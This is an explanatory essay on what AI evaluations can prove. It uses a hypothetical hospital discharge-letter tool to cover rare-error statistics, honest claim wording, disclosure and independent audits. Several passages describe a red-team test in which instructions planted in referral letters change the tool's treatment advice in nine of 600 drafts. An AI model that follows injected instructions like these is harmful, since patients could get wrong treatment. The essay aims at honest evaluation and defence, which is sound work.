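Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the exact figure for 1 in 100,000 as 299,572. To support a claim like the one Pieces advertised, the discharge tool's vendor would therefore need to review nearly two years of the tool's entire output if reviewers caught 80% of severe errors. Finding a single severe error would raise the requirement further, to about 474,000 drafts, even if reviewers caught every one.

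The 80% is itself an estimate. If it came from reviewers catching 40 of 50 planted errors, their true success rate could plausibly be as low as 67%, in which case the vendor would need about 450,000 drafts.

The rule of three also depends on several assumptions:

- The drafts are a random sample of those the claim covers.
- One draft's errors do not make errors in another more likely.
- The error rate stays the same, so the vendor does not change the tool during the test.
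- Reviewers recognise every severe error, or the vendor has measured how many they miss.
- The vendor reports every test it ran. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, a test of 3,000 drafts has a 5% chance of coming out clean, so a vendor that ran ten such tests would have a 40% chance of at least one clean result to advertise.

The assumption that the drafts are independent can easily be wrong. Suppose the 3,000 drafts came from 300 doctors with ten patients each, and a doctor who writes confusing notes tends to cause several errors. Kaur gives the usual correction, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of drafts in each group and ρ measures how similar the drafts within a group are. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 drafts carry about as much information as 1,579 independent ones. The bound on severe errors rises to roughly 0.19%, or 380 a year. Kaur treats this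 correction as an approximation and recommends calculating the published figure with a model that accounts for the grouping.

Evaluators also have to use the same unit in the numerator and denominator of a rate. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled. Readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, even though users receive individual responses.

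For very rare errors, the vendor may do better to change the design and make a claim about the new design. If software copies the allergy line from the record and the model cannot edit it, engineers can inspect the code and test every route by which text reaches the line. The vendor could then truthfully say, without reading 375,000 drafts, that the model does not write the allergy line.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) shows how to word a clean result accurately. Its evaluation method produced no false alarms on 20 components, which puts the upper limit on its false-alarm rate at 13.9%. This was below the 20% tolerance the researchers had set beforehand, so the method passed. They claim only that false alarms stay within this limit for components sampled in the same way, and explicitly reject the wording that the method "has no false positives".

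### What each kind of evidence can support

| Evidence | What the vendor can claim | What it cannot claim |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis on paper | Which hazards it looked for, with whom, and what it changed as a result | That the list is complete, or how often any hazard occurs |
| Controlled test | The error rate of a named version on drafts like those tested, and an upper limit for errors it did not see | The rate in other wards, or the number of errors that reach patients |
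| Attack test | What particular testers achieved with stated access and time | That other attackers would fail, or how many attacks will succeed in a year |
| Field data | What people reported, or the error rate in a random sample of live letters | An error rate based on reports alone, or safety because nobody complained |

In the attack test described earlier, planted instructions changed the treatment advice in nine of 600 drafts, or 1.5%, the same rate as for unsupported statements. The vendor can multiply the rate for unsupported statements by 200,000 to estimate a yearly total, but it cannot do this with the attack result, because the number of real attacks depends on who wants to attack the hospital.

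The 600 planted instructions may not count as 600 trials. Kaur argues that when testers adapt each attempt to the last, the whole campaign is one trial, and an independent repeat means starting again with new testers. How strongly a failed campaign counts as evidence that the tool is sound then depends on how often the same testers break other systems, both weak and sound. If they break 90% of weak systems and 10% of sound ones, a failed campaign divides the odds that the tool is weak by nine. If they break 90% of weak systems and 85% of sound ones, it reduces those odds by only a third.

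The vendor could measure the first of these rates by having the testers attack a system it knows is weak. Kaur found that developers often build such systems but almost never report the result. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) adds that running the same procedure on two systems does not by itself make their attack success rates comparable.

Combining two sound results can also produce an unsound claim. Suppose a separate study found that clinicians catch half of all planted errors. The vendor might multiply 1.5% by one half and advertise that only 0.75% of signed letters contain an unsupported statement. That figure would be justified only if the planted errors were as hard to spot as real ones and the clinicians were equally busy in both settings. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) recommends recording what each step in such an argument assumes. It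 uses a case from legal research to show that a benchmark and a study of real use can both be sound without supporting a joint conclusion.

### Rewriting three bad claims

| Bad claim | Supportable version |
|---|---|
| "Hallucination-free" | "In 3,000 test drafts from version 3.2, reviewers found 45 with at least one statement that the patient's record did not support." |
| "Secure" | "The tool can open one patient's record at a time and cannot send anything. Four testers who knew our defences planted instructions in 600 referral letters. Nine changed the treatment advice in a draft, and none revealed another patient's data." |
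| "Anonymous" | "We remove names, addresses and dates of birth from letters before we use them for testing. In a check of 400 letters, 10 still contained one of these. People who know a patient may also recognise the illness, so we protect these letters as personal data." |

"Hallucination-free" means a true rate of zero, which no sample can establish. "Secure" doesn't specify the attacker, their goal or their level of access, so readers may assume the system is protected against everyone. The new version reports nine successful attacks, but a hospital can act on it, for instance by having clinicians check any treatment advice that came from a referral.

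The claim about anonymity is different because the vendor has evidence against it, so the vendor has to drop the word and describe what it did instead.

### The discharge tool's full statement

Combining these results, the vendor could publish the following for hospitals:

> Version 3.2 drafts discharge letters for adult medical and surgical wards, and a clinician must check and sign every letter. We have not tested it in children's, maternity or psychiatric wards. In September 2026, clinicians from outside our company compared 3,000 drafts, chosen at random from four hospitals, with the patients' records. They found a statement the record did not support in 45 drafts, or 15 in every 1,000 (the true rate could plausibly be 11 to 20), and something important missing in 210, or 70 in every 1,000 (plausibly 61 to 80). They found no error likely to cause death or lasting injury, but when we planted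 50 such errors in other drafts, they caught only 40. Allowing for this, up to about 250 of the 200,000 drafts the tool writes each year could contain one. Few of these patients had an allergy recorded only in free-text notes, so we ask clinicians to check those notes before signing. In 500 further letters we found no marked text from another patient's record, though the true rate could be as high as 6 in every 1,000. Four security testers who knew our defences planted instructions in 600 referral letters. Nine changed the treatment advice in a draft, and clinicians caught five of these. None revealed another patient's data. Other attackers might do better, and we have told every customer how to reduce this risk. We have not measured how many ordinary errors clinicians catch before signing. A university statistician, whom we paid, checked these figures against the raw results. They apply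 until 30 September 2027, or until we change the model, its instructions or the software around it. Errors can be reported to the address on each letter.

The statement gives most rates per 1,000 because readers misjudge figures with different denominators. It leaves the attack result as nine of 600 so that nobody scales it up to a yearly total. The figure of 250 is higher than the earlier 200 because it allows for errors the reviewers missed, although it assumes they caught exactly 80%.

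A patient needs a much shorter statement, printed on the letter itself: "Software drafted this letter from your hospital record and your doctor checked it. Please look at the allergies and medicines, and call us if anything is wrong." The statement names the allergies and medicines, rather than giving a general warning about mistakes, because errors there could do the most harm and the patient may have more accurate information than the record.

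### When a claim expires

A public statement about a tool will stay online, in tenders and in old brochures after the tool has changed. The FTC's order against Workado requires the company to have evidence each time it repeats a claim, and that evidence must be sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness". CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* interprets this to mean that the company must repeat the tests every time. The quoted wording seems less strict. It requires evidence that is still good, so a recent test of an unchanged product could be enough.

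Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend publishing the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdrawing the finding when an assumption fails. The discharge tool's figures would lapse if its language model were replaced, and the security result could lapse even if the tool stayed the same, because somebody might publish a new kind of attack.

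Some changes are unannounced, such as when doctors start writing their notes differently. The vendor could have reviewers read 500 live drafts every three months, using the same definitions as in the test. If the true rate were still 1.5%, they would find unsupported statements in 15 or more drafts only about one time in 100. A count that high would be a good reason to suspend the claim and investigate. The vendor also needs a list of everywhere the claim appears, including resellers' websites, to be able to withdraw the claim.

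### The dispute over how much to publish

Few vendors publish a statement this detailed, and some of their reasons deserve a hearing.

Supporters of fuller disclosure argue that buyers cannot choose well without it and that outsiders cannot find mistakes in results they never see. ISED recommends transparency by default, including details of the method, version, uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders usually can't tell from public information whether a developer softened or withheld bad results. Current practice gives reason to worry, because Kaur looked at nine disclosures by leading AI developers and found only one result that gave both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact total.

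Others object that disclosure helps attackers. ISED itself accepts this for tests of misuse, where full publication could give the public a step-by-step guide to attacking the system. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well without being any better.

A second objection is that people misread numbers. If one vendor publishes 45 faulty drafts in 3,000 and a competitor publishes nothing, a hurried buyer may conclude that the competitor's tool is safer. Lawyers add that authorities can challenge any published figure. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that standards of evidence for claims about AI performance are still developing, so a careful vendor cannot be sure its test will satisfy them.

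Attackers could use the wording of the nine successful instructions, but they would learn little from the count except that the tool has a weakness. Test records and attack instructions can therefore stay private while the rates, definitions and sample sizes are made public. Readers may misread the counts, but explaining them clearly is a better response than withholding them, because buyers who have no figures will rely on brochures instead.

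The legal objection is harder to answer. Advertising law requires companies to have evidence for the claims they make, so a vendor that makes no claims about errors needs no evidence about them. A vendor that publishes honest figures takes on legal risk and may lose sales. Three compromises are meant to reduce these risks.

### Delaying the technical detail

In coordinated disclosure, a practice from software security, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the developer and publishes the details after an agreed period. The developer gets time to fix the flaw, and the prospect of publication gives it a reason to hurry.

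This would work for the nine instructions, with some changes. Many weaknesses of language models have no complete fix, so a promise to publish "once we have resolved the issue" could postpone publication forever. It would be better to set a fixed date, say 90 days away, and allow a short extension if an independent person agrees that publication would still do serious harm. But hospitals need to know immediately that a referral letter can change the tool's treatment advice, and that they can reduce the risk by stopping the tool from reading outside documents. They can act on this without seeing the instructions.

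Other vendors that use the same language model may have the same weakness, and telling them is harder. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents. Nine allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organisations, and only three accepted anonymous reports. Most collected the model's name but not the details developers need to fix the problem, such as the model's version or how the person had accessed it. Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to several developers and registries at once.

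Delaying publication of a flaw's details is harmful if attackers find the flaw in the meantime. Delay therefore suits flaws that are hard to find and that customers can guard against without the details.

### Reporting confidentially to regulators

The vendor could give a regulator the full results, including the nine instructions, and publish only the statement. The regulator could then check that the public figures match the full results. ISED suggests a similar division of information among the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the system's developer.

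Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, published a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) about weaknesses that their unreleased models had helped find in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery, but they still advise readers to move to newer encryption standards that do not share the weaknesses. The government has publicly called for the same move.

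Readers cannot check everything in the statement, though. The companies say they reported promptly to the government, but without the dates, outsiders cannot tell how promptly. They also have to trust the companies' claim that there is no immediate threat to the public.

A confidential report about the discharge tool would be even weaker if the regulator had nobody able to assess it. The vendor might also advertise that it "reports all results to the regulator", which many hospitals would take to mean that the regulator had approved the tool. Confidential information can also take a long time to reach the public. The FTC, for example, expects to keep most investigations into the evidence behind advertising private until they are complete. Confidential reporting works best for details that would help an attacker, and is a poor substitute for telling hospitals the error rate.

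### Independent audits

An auditor could see both the raw results and the attack instructions, then publish a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. Brundage and colleagues propose this for the most advanced AI companies, because much of the relevant information is legitimately confidential and takes expertise to interpret. They describe four levels of assurance, from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where auditors can rule out serious deception. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. The board, and in some cases the regulator, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version.

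An audit is worth little if the company can decide what the auditor publishes. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed that evaluators should be independent. That month, The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported on a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that set conditions for evaluators working inside the two companies. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), two people familiar with the talks said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. The sources were anonymous, and the final terms may be better because the negotiations had not finished.

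The companies' concern is reasonable, since an evaluator could take confidential methods to a competitor. However, another of Reuters' sources said that information companies consider secret can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. If a company alone decides what to remove, it may remove a passage that explains a danger.

The discharge tool's vendor and its auditor could agree on rules for publishing the results before anyone sees them. The vendor could correct factual errors and ask the auditor to withhold attack instructions or trade secrets, but the auditor would make the final decision and describe what kind of information it had left out. The auditor would also disclose who paid for the work. Even then, an auditor that depends on vendors for future contracts has a reason to be lenient. Hospitals could reduce this incentive by choosing the auditor jointly and sharing the cost.

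An audit may also lower the vendor's legal risk, since a figure that an outsider has checked is easier to defend. But a vendor with poor results can still decline to hire an auditor and keep the commercial advantage of not publishing them. Hospitals could remove that advantage by requiring every vendor that bids for a contract to provide the same audited figures, defined the same way.
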